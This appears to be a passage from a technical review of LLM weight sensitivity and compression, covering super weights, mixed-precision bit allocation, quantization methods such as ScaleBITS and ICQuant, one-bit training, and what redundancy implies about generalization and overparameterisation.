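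Which channels carry massive activations depends largely on the random seed. McClendon and colleagues compared three training runs of Pythia-410m that differed only in their seed, and no channel appeared in the top three of more than one run. Within a run, the top three channels were settled after about 4,000 of 143,000 steps. Weight decay limits how large the activations grow. In a small model, the peak size was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the decay coefficient, so quadrupling the coefficient would roughly halve the peak. Developers could therefore use weight decay during training to make a model easier to compress.

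### Finding super weights

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the deletion experiment. They first used the positions that Yu and colleagues had identified, and all five models collapsed. They then tried five further models, deleting the two largest down-projection weights in each:

| Model | How they chose the weights | Perplexity, before → after |
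|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Published positions | 13.09 → 47,951 |
| OLMo-7B | Published positions | 9.59 → 42,024 |
| Phi-3-mini | Published positions | 9.48 → 3,543 |
| Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B | Published positions | Too large to represent |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Largest weights | 11.96 → 11.96 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Largest weights | 12.21 → 12.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-9B | Largest weights | Changed by less than 0.2% |

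The rise for OLMo-1B is 3,663-fold. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that super weights are not universal, but their second set of tests can't establish this because they searched those five models only by weight size, which the tests show is a poor way to find super weights. Deleting the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B does nothing, even though they are bigger than those in OLMo-1B.

The method of Yu and colleagues looks for activations instead and needs only one prompt:

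1. Run the prompt and record the largest input and the largest output of the down projection in every layer.
2. Find a layer where both are far larger than elsewhere.
3. Note the hidden unit of the large input and the channel of the large output. The weight that connects them is the candidate. In the usual storage layout, the output channel comes first, so the super weight of Llama-7B is entry [3968, 7003].
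4. Set it to zero and repeat until the very large activations are gone.

Most of the models examined had no more than three super weights, and Phi-3-mini had the most, with six. All the super weights were in down projections, usually in early layers.

A final deletion test is worthwhile for each candidate, because a consistent activation spike doesn't establish that a weight is critical. In OLMo-1B, Subramanian and colleagues found nine positions, spread over layers 1 to 12, that produced the largest activations in all 1,000 text samples they tried. The published list has only two super weights for this model, both in layer 1.

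In mixture-of-experts models, whole subnetworks can play a similar role. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that the model's computation depends heavily on a very small number of experts.

### Training only the most important weights

Since super weights matter so much, one might expect them to be good weights to train when adapting a model to a new task. Subramanian and colleagues tested this on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice science questions:

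| Trained part of OLMo-1B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.7% |
| 100 super weights | 25.3% |
| 4,096 super weights | 26.3% |
| The same 4,096 and their neighbours, about 36,900 in all | 25.6% |
| 4,096 random weights in the same matrices | 64.2% |
| A rank-8 update to the same matrices | 68.8% |

Training the "super weights" reduced the model's accuracy to chance. The label is loose, because most of the 4,096 weights in the set must be large weights rather than true super weights. Subramanian and colleagues attribute the failure to changing isolated weights while the rest of the layer stays fixed, but the randomly chosen weights were just as isolated.

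The step size may be a better explanation. The optimiser, AdamW, moves every weight by a similar amount per step, regardless of its sensitivity. With the settings used, a weight could move by about 0.04 over training, a fifth of the average size of these weights. More than a third of the weights did change by over 10 per cent. Repeating the experiment with a much lower learning rate would test this explanation. In either case, a high sensitivity score means that changing a weight has a large effect, which can easily be harmful.

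### How many bits each weight should get

Most models are stored with the same number of bits for every weight. If some weights are more sensitive than others, it is better to give the sensitive ones more bits and the rest fewer.

Suppose we store a weight with b bits by dividing a fixed range into 2^b equal steps and rounding to the nearest one. Each extra bit halves the step and so halves the typical error. If the loss is quadratic, the damage falls to a quarter. Ignoring interactions between weights, the total damage is

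D = Σ s_i 2^(−2b_i)

where s_i is proportional to the curvature for weight i times the square of its range. We want the smallest D for a fixed average of B bits. At the best allocation, moving a little precision from one weight to another can't help, so an extra fraction of a bit must reduce the damage equally everywhere. With a Lagrange multiplier μ for the budget, this condition is

2 ln 2 · s_i 2^(−2b_i) = μ for every weight i

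All the weights therefore do the same damage. Taking logarithms, and choosing μ so that the average is B, gives

b_i = B + ½ log₂(s_i / G)

where G is the geometric mean of the scores. A weight with four times the score gets one more bit. For example, if four weights have scores of 1, 4, 4 and 16, G is 4. With an average of 3 bits, they should get 2, 3, 3 and 4 bits. Each then does 1/16 of a unit of damage, or 0.25 in total, compared with 0.39 if every weight gets 3 bits.

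With equal bits, the average damage per weight is A × 2^(−2B), where A is the ordinary mean of the scores. With the best allocation it is G × 2^(−2B). Equal bits would therefore need ½ log₂(A/G) more bits per weight to do as well. For lognormal scores, A/G is e^(σ²/2), so the saving is

σ² / (4 ln 2) bits per weight

With the sigma of 1.25 estimated earlier for Llama 3.2 1B, the saving is about 0.56 bits. Alternatively, we could use the same memory and reduce the damage by 54 per cent.

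Doubling sigma quadruples this saving. The sigma of 1.25 describes the spread in estimated damage after rounding, and some of that spread comes from whether a weight happened to lie close to a stored value. An allocation based on curvature can't exploit that part. Fisher scores are squares, so their sigma could be about twice as large, which would give a saving of 2.25 bits. At that sigma, the formula would also give many weights a negative number of bits in a model that averages 2 bits per weight. In practice these weights get zero bits, which prunes them.

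### The cost of uneven precision

To read a model with varying bit widths, the computer needs the width of each weight. With a sigma of 1.25, the ideal widths have a standard deviation of 0.9 bits. Once rounded to whole numbers, they take about 1.9 bits per weight to record with the best possible code. This is more than three times what varying the widths saves, so choosing a width for every weight makes the model larger.

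GPU hardware is a further obstacle, because GPUs multiply matrices in small rectangular tiles and process many tiles at once. If weights take up different numbers of bits, a tile's position in memory depends on everything stored before it. *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem for a method that gives short codes to common weight values and long codes to rare ones. It compresses each tile separately, stores an index of where each tile starts, and decodes a tile just before the GPU multiplies it. The method can shrink models without changing any weight because weights in the 16-bit format bf16 carry only about 11 to 12 bits of information. Qwen-14B ran up to 1.2 times as fast because the freed memory allowed larger batches.

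Sharing one bit width across a block of weights solves both problems if the sensitive weights are in the same blocks. In ScaleBITS, Li and colleagues found that sensitive weights tend to lie in a few rows and columns. This is because a weight's gradient is the backpropagated error of its row times the activation of its column.

Suppose a matrix has four rows with factors of 10, 1, 10 and 1, and four columns with the same factors. If we cut it into two-by-two blocks, every block contains scores of 100, 10, 10 and 1. The blocks are equally sensitive, so varying the width between them saves nothing. But if we sort the rows and columns first, one block contains only 100s, two contain only 10s and one contains only 1s. Varying the width then saves 0.8 bits per weight. Reordering doesn't change what the network computes, provided that connected layers use matching orders.

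Li and colleagues divide the weights into blocks of 64 by 128 and give each block a width of 1 to 8 bits per weight. Recording the width takes only three bits for each block of 8,192 weights. Their search starts with equal widths and gives more bits to the most sensitive blocks until it reaches the memory budget. It then repeatedly moves bits from the least to the most sensitive blocks, and undoes any round that raises the loss. For Llama-3-8B, the search took 16 to 36 rounds and at most an hour on one GPU. A test multiplication took 58.0 microseconds with a mixture of 2, 4 and 8 bits, compared with 57.8 microseconds with 4 bits throughout.

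We can check the predicted saving of 0.56 bits per weight against the ScaleBITS results. At 3.1 bits, plain rounding raised the loss of Llama-2-7B by 0.19, while the same rounding with ScaleBITS widths raised it by 0.075. If each extra bit cuts the loss increase to a quarter, the ScaleBITS widths save 0.67 bits per weight. The same calculation gives 0.96 bits for Llama-3-8B. Near 2 or 3 bits, each extra bit may reduce the increase somewhat more. If it cuts the increase to a sixth, the savings are 0.5 and 0.7 bits, close to or above the prediction.

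### Methods that protect sensitive weights

The simplest alternative to varying the bit width is to keep a few sensitive weights at full precision. SqueezeLLM, for example, stores 0.05 per cent of the weights separately in 16 bits. Even with another 16 bits to record each position, this adds only 0.016 bits per weight on average. Yu and colleagues found that these separately stored weights always included the super weights.

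They also tried protecting the super weights alone. Their method clips the other unusually large weights, rounds everything, and then restores the super weights' original values. Large weights and activations make rounding less accurate because they widen the range it has to cover. If most values lie between −1 and 1 and one is 1,000, 8 bits give steps of about 4, and the ordinary values all round to the same number.

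For activations, Yu and colleagues replace the super activation with the median before rounding, then restore the original value. With 8-bit weights and activations, this reduced Llama-7B's perplexity from 5.83 to 5.74, compared with 5.68 at full precision. SmoothQuant, which rescales every channel and needs calibration data, reached 5.71. Yu and colleagues' method removed about three quarters of the damage from rounding on OLMo-7B, but only 14 per cent on Mistral-7B.

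A low-rank correction is a poor way to restore a super weight. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) reports that restoring the super weight in Llama-2-7B took a correction of rank at least 1,500. Storing that weight separately takes only its value and position.

Another method is to scale sensitive channels. AWQ multiplies all the weights in an input channel by a factor before rounding and divides the channel's activations by the same factor. The two changes would cancel without rounding. When the weights are rounded, dividing the activations also divides the error. The rounding steps stay the same size unless the enlarged weights stretch the range, which makes the steps larger for neighbouring weights too. Yu and colleagues found that AWQ had scaled up the super weight in Llama-7B by a factor of 12, which is like giving it about 3.6 extra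 bits.

A sensitivity-weighted codebook uses the same number of bits for every weight but chooses the stored values to fit the sensitive weights more closely. SqueezeLLM, as Hu and colleagues describe it, uses K-means clustering weighted by an estimate of the curvature. If weights of 0.1 and 0.3 have to share a value, their ordinary average is 0.2. But if the first is nine times as sensitive, the weighted average is 0.12, and using it reduces the weighted squared error from 0.10 to 0.036. Running the model doesn't require a record of which weights were sensitive, so the only extra storage is a short table of values.

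The exact stored values can matter little. Aizpurua, Singh and Orús (2026), in *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models*, replaced the weights of each matrix in Llama-3.1-8B with 16 to 64 shared values, which raised perplexity from 8.64 to 9.08. They then replaced the 32 shared values of one middle-layer matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. Perplexity rose to 9.76, but only to 9.17 when they sorted the random numbers to keep the weights in the same order. Randomly swapping the original shared values raised it to 20.7.

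Preserving the order alone was not enough. A transformation that did so but made the variance 55 times larger raised perplexity to 1,160, and restoring the mean and variance brought it back to 9.09. Early layers were more sensitive to such changes. These experiments support using coarse codebooks, although a codebook of 16 to 64 values still requires 4 to 6 bits per weight before further compression.

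*ICQuant* (Li, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) uses two codebooks for each row, one for the largest 5 per cent of the weights and one for the rest. In Llama-2-7B, the largest 5 per cent take up about half the range, so separating them halves the range of each group. This has the same effect as adding one bit of precision per weight. To record which weights are large, ICQuant stores the gap between each large weight and the next, usually in 6 bits. This takes 0.31 bits per weight, close to the theoretical minimum of 0.29.

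The table compares several methods on Llama-2-7B, without fine-tuning. The original model's perplexity is 5.12. GPTQ rounds one column at a time and adjusts the remaining columns, and QTIP encodes groups of weights together.

| Method | Bits | Perplexity near 3 bits | Perplexity near 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding | 3.1 / 2.1 | 6.20 | about 5,000 |
| GPTQ | 3.1 / 2.1 | 5.67 | 16.7 |
| SlimLLM (widths by channel group) | 3.1 / 2.1 | 5.81 | 15.4 |
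| ScaleBITS (widths by block) | 3.1 / 2.1 | 5.52 | 7.49 |
| QTIP | 3.0 / 2.0 | 5.38 | 6.82 |
| ICQuant (separate codebook for large weights) | 3.31 / 2.31 | 5.35 | 6.75 |

The choice of method matters far more near 2 bits than near 3, but small differences in storage matter too. ICQuant uses 0.21 bits more than ScaleBITS, which near 2 bits could by itself explain its lower perplexity. Comparing ICQuant with SqueezeLLM is more controlled because both use the same kind of codebook, though SqueezeLLM keeps large weights in 16 bits. In a test with shorter texts, SqueezeLLM had a perplexity of 10.79 at 2.22 bits, and ICQuant had 7.21 at 2.31 bits.

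Perplexity can again be misleading. When Llama-3-70B was quantized to about 2 bits per weight, a fine-tuned QTIP model had a lower perplexity than ICQuant, 4.97 against 5.65. But it answered only 28 per cent of ARC-Challenge questions correctly, close to guessing, while ICQuant answered 51 per cent correctly.

### Are large weights the sensitive ones?

Li, Hanna and colleagues plotted Fisher scores against weight values for two rows of Llama-2-7B and found that the largest weights had clearly lower scores than those near zero. They argue that storing large weights in 16 bits is therefore wasteful, although many methods protect these weights on the assumption that they are the most sensitive.

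Both views can be right, because they concern different changes to the weights. Fisher scores compare the effects of changing each weight by the same absolute amount, such as a rounding error on a fixed grid. Deleting a weight changes it by its whole size. If a weight is four times as large as its neighbour and has half the Fisher score, rounding it does half as much damage, but deleting it does eight times as much.

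The deletion experiment on Llama-7B fits this explanation. Deleting the 7,000 largest weights, about one in a million, raised perplexity from 5.67 to 6.08, which is a large increase for so small a fraction. Large weights can therefore be important to keep without needing precise values. Quantizing them separately still helps, because it gives the other weights a narrower range and finer steps.

The positions of the weights also suggest that the large weights are mostly not the sensitive ones. In most matrices, a statistical test found no departure from an even scatter of large weights in about 97 per cent of rows, but more than half of the rows in the attention output matrices failed the test. By contrast, the sensitive weights that Li and colleagues mapped for ScaleBITS were concentrated in particular rows and columns. The Fisher plots, however, cover only two rows of one model. Computing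 the correlation between size and Fisher score for every matrix would show whether the pattern is general.

### Models trained at one bit

A model can also use very low precision from the start of training. In BitNet, every weight in a matrix is either +1 or −1 times a shared scale. *pQuant* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared Optimal Brain Surgeon scores in the last feed-forward layer of a 16-bit Llama model and a BitNet model, both with 3 billion parameters. The Llama model had a small group of highly sensitive weights, while the scores in BitNet were nearly even. Zhang and colleagues call this evenness "parameter democratization" and consider it a likely reason one-bit models perform worse.

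Some of this evenness comes from the format. The score is the squared weight divided by a quantity that depends only on the inputs. In a one-bit matrix all the squared weights are equal, so every weight in a column must have the same score. Even scores are not necessarily a defect, because the best bit allocation also makes all the weights do equal damage. After ScaleBITS redistributed the bits in Llama-3-8B, the sensitivity of its layers was much more even.

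Zhang and colleagues tried to restore the unevenness by adding a small 8-bit branch to each feed-forward block. It holds 4 to 5 per cent of the model's weights, and the rest have one bit. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens:

| Model | Bits per weight | Perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit model | 16 | 14.4 | 45.4% |
| BitNet1.58 | 2 | 16.9 | 44.4% |
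| pQuant | 1.35 | 17.2 | 44.0% |
| BitNet | 1 | 21.8 | 42.6% |

The extra 0.35 bits removed most of the gap between one-bit BitNet and the two-bit model. Keeping 8 per cent of BitNet's weights at high precision worked much worse than pQuant's 8-bit branch, which holds 5 per cent of the weights, so the design of the branch matters as well as its size. After training, the scores in pQuant were uneven again. But this doesn't establish that evenness caused the original problem, because pQuant multiplies the output of the 8-bit branch by about 2 and that of the one-bit branch by about 0.2. At equal weight sizes and inputs, this scaling alone makes the squared effect of a weight in the 8-bit branch about 100 times as large.

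### How low precision can go

Quantizing an existing model to about 4 bits per weight usually preserves most of its quality. With ICQuant, the perplexity of Llama-2-7B rose from 5.12 to 5.16 at 4.31 bits. Near 2 bits, the result depends heavily on the model. At 2.31 bits, perplexity rose by 32 per cent for Llama-2-7B but more than doubled for Llama-3-8B, from 5.54 to 11.53. One possible reason is that newer models are trained on far more text per weight, and Hu and colleagues cite evidence that such models are harder to quantize.

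Below 2 bits per weight, training a model at low precision has a clear advantage over compressing it after training. Zhang and colleagues compared their pQuant model, which has 2.6 billion parameters at 1.35 bits, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model compressed to 1.61 bits after training. The pQuant model had an average accuracy of 47.1 per cent, compared with 41.8 per cent for the Llama-2 model, although it had learned from about a twentieth as much text. It was the largest model they trained, so its advantage remains untested at the size of current large language models.

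## What redundancy does and does not show about an overparameterised model

Compression results matter to anyone who has to fit a model into memory. People also use them to support claims about how networks learn and work, but successful compression is only part of the evidence for any of these claims. Examples include the claims that a large network is really a small one, that training never needed the extra weights, that bigger models have more weights to spare, and that a low-scoring weight does nothing.

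### "The model is really small, so it generalises"

A network generalises if it does about as well on new examples as on its training examples. Classical theory bounds the gap in performance using the number of parameters, but these bounds are useless for large networks. Compression-based bounds instead use the number of bits needed to describe the trained network.

Suppose we fix a code before seeing the data, so that every network we might end up with has a description of some length. Any one network could look much better on the training examples than it really is, but only by an unlikely coincidence. Few networks have short descriptions, so it is also unlikely that any of them benefits from such a coincidence, whichever one training picks. If the description takes k bits and there are m independent training examples, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ the test error exceeds the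 training error by no more than

√((k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

The standard MNIST network of Schoots and colleagues has 266,200 weights, or about 8.5 million bits at 32 bits each. With 60,000 training images and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 7.0. An error rate can't exceed 1, so this bound is vacuous, meaning it rules nothing out. If we could describe an equally accurate network in 20,000 bits, the formula would give 0.34. That would be a real guarantee, but a weak one, because such networks misclassify only a few per cent of new images.

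Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, point out that a description of a network is informative only if it is much shorter than the list of training labels, because otherwise the network could have memorised them. The labels of 60,000 digits take about 200,000 bits, so the MNIST network would have to shrink to well below 0.75 bits per weight. Typical networks are far above this, so Achille and colleagues study how the description length changes as the tolerated loss increases, and attach little meaning to the length itself.

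Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger Generalization Bounds for Deep Nets via a Compression Approach*, proved bounds of this kind for networks that they compressed with random projections. Baykal and colleagues applied the argument to CoreNet, which gives a direct link between sensitivity scores and generalisation. Their bound on the compressed network's test error is the share of training examples that the original network fails to classify by a margin γ, plus a term that grows in proportion to

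(L R / γ) √(T / n)

L is the number of layers, including the input, R is the size of the largest output vector, and n is the number of examples. T is the sum of all the sensitivities, with each layer's sensitivities multiplied by the squared cancellation ratios of that layer and all later ones. If a few weights in each unit have most of the influence, T can be small, which makes the bound tighter.

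Baykal and colleagues give no numerical value for the bound in their main text. For a network with two hidden layers of 300 units and ten outputs, trained on 60,000 examples, the extra term is about 5.7 before constants and logarithms if the sensitivities in each unit add up to 5, every cancellation ratio is 2, and R equals γ. The bound is then vacuous, and it applies only to the compressed network, not the original.

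Language models are trained on much more data, and their generalization bounds have improved quickly. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) used extreme compression to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds. According to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), those bounds held only for compressed versions of GPT-2 that wrote ungrammatical text. The later paper counts each token, rather than each document, as a data point and extends the bounds to models with up to 70 billion parameters.

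Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the result further. In their bound, the loss per token on new text exceeds the training loss by at most

C ln V + √(2C) + v√C + q

where C is the number of stored bits per training token times ln 2, V is the size of the vocabulary, v measures how much the loss varies between tokens, and q is the rise in loss from quantization. In their example, a model with 3 bits per weight and 20 training tokens per weight has a bound of about 1.8. Its training loss is about 2, and random guessing would give about 11. In terms of perplexity, a model that scores 7 on its training text is guaranteed to score no worse than about 45 on new text. The actual gap is far smaller when a model sees each text only once. The guarantee is also narrower than it sounds, because it concerns new next tokens in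 contexts from the training text.

The formula doesn't require any redundancy. LLaMA-3-8B has almost 1,900 training tokens per weight. If none of that text was repeated, the formula gives a bound of about 0.2 for the uncompressed model, which stores 16 bits per weight. This is much tighter than the bound for the 3-bit model because there is more data per stored bit. The bound would be the same if every weight mattered equally.

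Finzi and colleagues also give evidence that large models contain less information than their size suggests. They consider a sender and a receiver who start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes each piece of text using the current network, and both then train on it. By the end, the receiver has the text and the trained network. The total number of bits sent, minus the number needed to encode the same text with the finished network, gives an estimate of how much information the network holds. In the Pythia models, this estimate grew roughly as the square root of the number of weights. If the trend continued, a model with 100 billion weights would hold about 2 bits per weight, but at the sizes they measured, 4-bit storage gave a lower figure than the estimate did.

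Even a perfect bound of this type limits only the gap between training and test performance. Code and a random seed are enough to describe an untrained network, so its description is tiny and its gap is close to zero, but it can't do anything useful. Mao and colleagues note that the same deep networks can fit arbitrary labels, so a short description is a property of a particular solution and not of the architecture.

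### Two other measures of size

Effective dimension counts directions in which the data or the loss constrains a model. Bi and Calhoun (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws*, use the standard formula for kernel ridge regression, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients:

N = Σ λ_i / (λ_i + c)

Here λ_i are the eigenvalues and c is the strength of the penalty. A direction with an eigenvalue far above c counts as almost 1, and one far below c counts as almost 0. If the eigenvalues are 100, 1 and 0.01, the effective dimension is about 1.5 when c is 1 and about 2.5 when c is 0.01. In this kind of regression, the error caused by noise in n examples is proportional to N/n. This error depends on the effective dimension rather than the parameter count, so a regression with far more parameters than examples need not overfit.

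The argument is weaker for neural networks because there is no obvious value for c, the eigenvalues depend on how each ReLU unit is scaled, and the result is a count of directions rather than weights.

The learning coefficient avoids the rescaling problem by measuring volume. It comes from singular learning theory, which studies models in which different parameter values can give the same predictions. Take all the weight settings near the trained ones that raise the loss by no more than ε. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^r, and r is the learning coefficient. For two weights, a and b, with the minimum at zero:

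| Rise in loss | Region where the rise is below ε | r |
|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | A disc | 1 |
| a² | A strip, because b is free | 1/2 |
| a²b² | A cross along both axes | 1/2 |

In the last case the curvature at the centre is zero in every direction, so the Hessian does not show that changing both weights together raises the loss. For an ordinary quadratic minimum with d weights, r is d/2, and redundancy makes it smaller. In Bayesian learning, the expected loss on new data exceeds the best possible loss by about r/n, so a model with smaller r generalises better in that setting.

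Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, tested whether the learning coefficient predicts how far one can compress a real model. They rounded the weights of Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters to evenly spaced values, and found the smallest number of intervals that kept the rise in loss below 0.5. They estimated the coefficient by moving the weights randomly around their trained values and measuring the average rise in loss. Over selected ranges of training checkpoints, the number of intervals was nearly linear in the estimated coefficient, with an R² of at least 0.98 for each model.

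This is the closest link so far between the theory and practical compression, but the R² is weaker evidence than it appears. Both quantities rise during training, so each would correlate with anything else that rises steadily. Urdshals and colleagues show that plotting the number of intervals against training steps gives similar curves. Their theory also predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of intervals, but they fitted the number of intervals itself. With a tolerance of 0.5, the leading term of their formula gives at most half a bit per weight. Their coarsest grid has three values and needs 1.6 bits per weight, so most of the bits must come from terms that the formula leaves out.

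They acknowledge that the estimates depend on the sampling method's settings and may be biased. When they pruned attention heads instead of rounding weights, the curves were too irregular to compare with the coefficient. A harder test would compare models with the same amount of training but different coefficients, for example because they were trained with different amounts of weight decay.

The direction of the trend counts against the original inference. Language models get better at predicting new text as training continues, but these models also became harder to compress. So the more compressible of two checkpoints of the same model is usually worse at predicting new text.

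### "The extra weights were never needed"

If a finished network works without certain weights, it doesn't follow that training could have managed without them. "Not needed" can mean at least three things, and each requires a different test:

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The finished network doesn't use the weights | Delete them and change nothing else |
| A network without them could do the task | Delete them and retrain the rest |
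| Training never needed them | Train the smaller network from the start, with the same data and computation |

The lottery ticket experiments are the best-known evidence for the third claim. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle and Carbin trained small image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and deleted the smallest weights. They then reset the remaining weights to their initial values and retrained the sparse network. Subnetworks with less than 10 to 20 per cent of the original weights matched the full network's accuracy. When the remaining weights started from new random values instead, the subnetworks learned more slowly and reached lower accuracy.

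So a sparse network could have learned the task, given the right connections and starting values. But Frankle and Carbin could only identify those connections by training the full network first. In larger networks, Frankle and colleagues later had to reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training rather than their initial values, so the full network's first training steps contributed too. According to *Frivolous Units*, Frankle and Carbin also suggested that wide networks may do well because they contain more potential winning tickets. If so, the extra weights help during training, even though most of them are not needed afterwards.

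Choosing which weights to delete before training has been less successful. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2021), also by Frankle and colleagues, compared SNIP with several similar methods. All beat random pruning, but none matched the accuracy of deleting small weights after training. Randomly shuffling the deleted positions within each layer did not reduce accuracy, so the methods were useful only for deciding how many weights each layer should keep.

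Another approach lets the connections change during training. In *Rigging the Lottery* (2020), Evci and colleagues kept the number of non-zero weights fixed by regularly deleting the smallest ones and adding as many new connections where the gradient was largest. Training therefore never needs the full network in memory, but over a run it tries many more connections than it keeps. This shows that the extra weights are unnecessary at any one moment, but not that they are unnecessary altogether.

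The ResNet-152 experiment on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet showed that how much performance a smaller network loses also depends on the task. An attempt to fine-tune only "super weights" failed, which showed that training cannot rely on the highest-scoring weights alone.

### "Larger models have more to spare"

*Frivolous Units* supports this claim for image classifiers. Its experiments varied the width of several networks from a quarter to four times the standard size, and test accuracy didn't fall as the networks grew. In some networks, the number of units that could be removed at random grew much faster than the width. In others, the units became more strongly correlated instead. Two sets of networks that differed only in weight initialisation developed these two different kinds of redundancy, so a test for only one kind can miss the other.

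Finzi and colleagues compared checkpoints of Pythia language models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. 4-bit quantization raised the loss less in larger models. They left out the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, because it failed to quantize properly.

The ratio of training tokens to weights strongly affects how much compression harms a model, so comparisons between models need to hold it fixed. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) found that quantization did less damage to models that were larger or had seen less text, and far more to small models with a lot of training. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar and colleagues, 2025) found that the damage grows with the amount of training data, eventually so much that further training makes the quantized model worse. The checkpoints of Urdshals and colleagues fit this pattern, since each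 model has a fixed size and became harder to compress as it saw more text.

The pattern may also explain why ICQuant did far more damage to Llama-3-8B than to Llama-2-7B near 2 bits. Llama-2-7B was trained on about 290 tokens per weight, and Llama-3-8B on almost 1,900. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same 15 trillion tokens as Llama-3-8B would have about 210 per weight. If compression damaged it less than the 8-billion-parameter model, that could be because it had learned less per weight.

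Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, instead test how well the rest of a model makes up for damage to one part. In their test, a sentence mentions Mary and John and stops just before naming the person John gives a drink to. The model should continue with "Mary". Attention heads called retrieval heads find the right name in the text and raise its logit, while copy-suppression heads lower it. The margin is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one.

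Damaging the retrieval heads reduces their direct contribution to the margin, and comparing that reduction with the actual fall in the margin shows how much the rest of the network compensates. If the heads contribute 0.5 less and the margin falls by 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for 60 per cent of the damage, leaving 40 per cent uncompensated. After 4-bit quantization of the retrieval heads, the uncompensated share was 55 per cent in Pythia-410M and 91 per cent in Pythia-12B, although it didn't rise steadily at the sizes in between. In OPT, another family of models, it rose from 41 per cent at 125 million parameters to 98 per cent at 6.7 billion.

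Part of the explanation is that suppression depends on retrieval. When the retrieval heads write a weaker signal, the suppression heads suppress less, which partly restores the margin. Suppression normally lowers the margin by about 1.1 logits in Pythia-410M but only 0.2 in Pythia-12B, so reducing it can restore less of the margin in the larger model. The combined response of other attention heads was also weaker in the larger models, though some backup remained. When Gupta and colleagues prevented 34 responding heads in Pythia-12B from reacting to the damage, the margin fell by a further 0.30.

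The ratio of training tokens to weights can't easily explain this trend, because by that measure the largest model should have been the most tolerant. All the Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is about 730 per weight for the smallest model in the comparison and 25 for the largest.

But the study measures only how well models repair damage of roughly equal size. The total harm is the direct damage times the share left unrepaired. That share is 0.55 in the smaller model and 0.91 in the larger one, so the larger model is still harmed less if quantization does less than 60 per cent as much direct damage to it. This is possible, because Gupta and colleagues had trouble doing enough damage at some sizes. In Pythia-2.8B, they quantized 170 heads and still didn't reach their target of 0.5 logits. The test also covers only one skill, in sentences built from templates. When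 they removed half of the eligible heads at random, repair showed no steady trend with size.

The two sets of results are therefore compatible. At a fixed training ratio, larger models can lose less on average when compressed to the same number of bits, even though particular skills have less redundancy. A compression method that passes its tests on a small model still needs testing on each skill in the large one.

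### "A low-scoring weight does nothing"

A weight with a low sensitivity score sometimes does nothing, as when it belongs to a unit that never switches on. More often, the low score only means that removing that weight alone made little difference on the inputs tested.

Those inputs may not include the ones for which the weight matters. A calibration set of 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens has about 262,000 tokens. If a fact appears once in ten million tokens, there is a 97 per cent chance that the set doesn't contain it. A larger set only partly solves the problem, because the score is usually an average. If removing a weight adds 5 to the loss on one token in a million, the average loss rises by only 0.000005.

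Gupta and colleagues cite several cases of such hidden damage. Hooker and colleagues (2019) found that compressing networks disproportionately worsens their performance on rare examples. Duan (2026) rounded the weights of Gemma-2-2B to 7 bits and found that perplexity improved slightly, although 18.7 per cent of the model's active internal features had degraded.

A component can also score low because backup components compensate when it is removed. In one test on Pythia-410M, Gupta and colleagues silenced retrieval heads that directly supplied 0.80 logits of a margin of about 4.3. The margin rose by 0.07, so these heads would count as slightly harmful under a score based on removal. When the researchers also held the suppression heads and the main backup heads at their normal outputs, the margin fell by 0.73, close to the 0.80 that the silenced heads had directly supplied.

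A group of units can even contain information that no single unit contains or is necessary for. Suppose a network has to store a number Y from 0 to 4, and R is a random number in the same range. Three units store Y + R, Y + 2R and Y + 3R, each as the remainder after division by 5. Each value looks random on its own, so reading a single unit reveals nothing about Y. Any two units are enough to work out Y, so deleting any one does no damage, but deleting two loses Y completely.

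Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025) define two measures in *Shannon observables* that separate these properties. The degree of redundancy is the sum of the information each source alone has about Y, divided by the information all the sources have together. The degree of vulnerability is the same ratio, except that the sum is of the information that would be lost if each source alone were missing. For three exact copies of Y, redundancy is 3 and vulnerability is 0. In the example above both are 0, so low vulnerability doesn't imply copies. The number of entropies needed to compute either measure grows only linearly with the number of sources, but neither measure examines every combination, so we can't use them to identify which groups are safe to remove.

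*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* tested some combinations of features in Geneformer, but its exhaustive part covered single features. It reports switching off each of 4,065 active features in one layer and looking for changes in the features of three later layers. Only eight had no effect above the threshold, and the median feature affected 284 later features. Each test used just 20 cells and checked thousands of later features, so some of these effects are probably due to chance. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that most features do nothing.

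The joint tests were much less complete. The ratio of 0.74 for pairs comes from 20 pairs in a companion study, and the ratio of 0.59 for triples comes from eight triples, most of them chosen from the same biological pathway. That one layer has about 8.3 million possible pairs. If three features each have an effect of 1 when switched off alone, these ratios give a joint effect of 1.48 for two and 1.77 for all three, so the third adds only 0.29. Adding up the single scores would overstate the group's importance.

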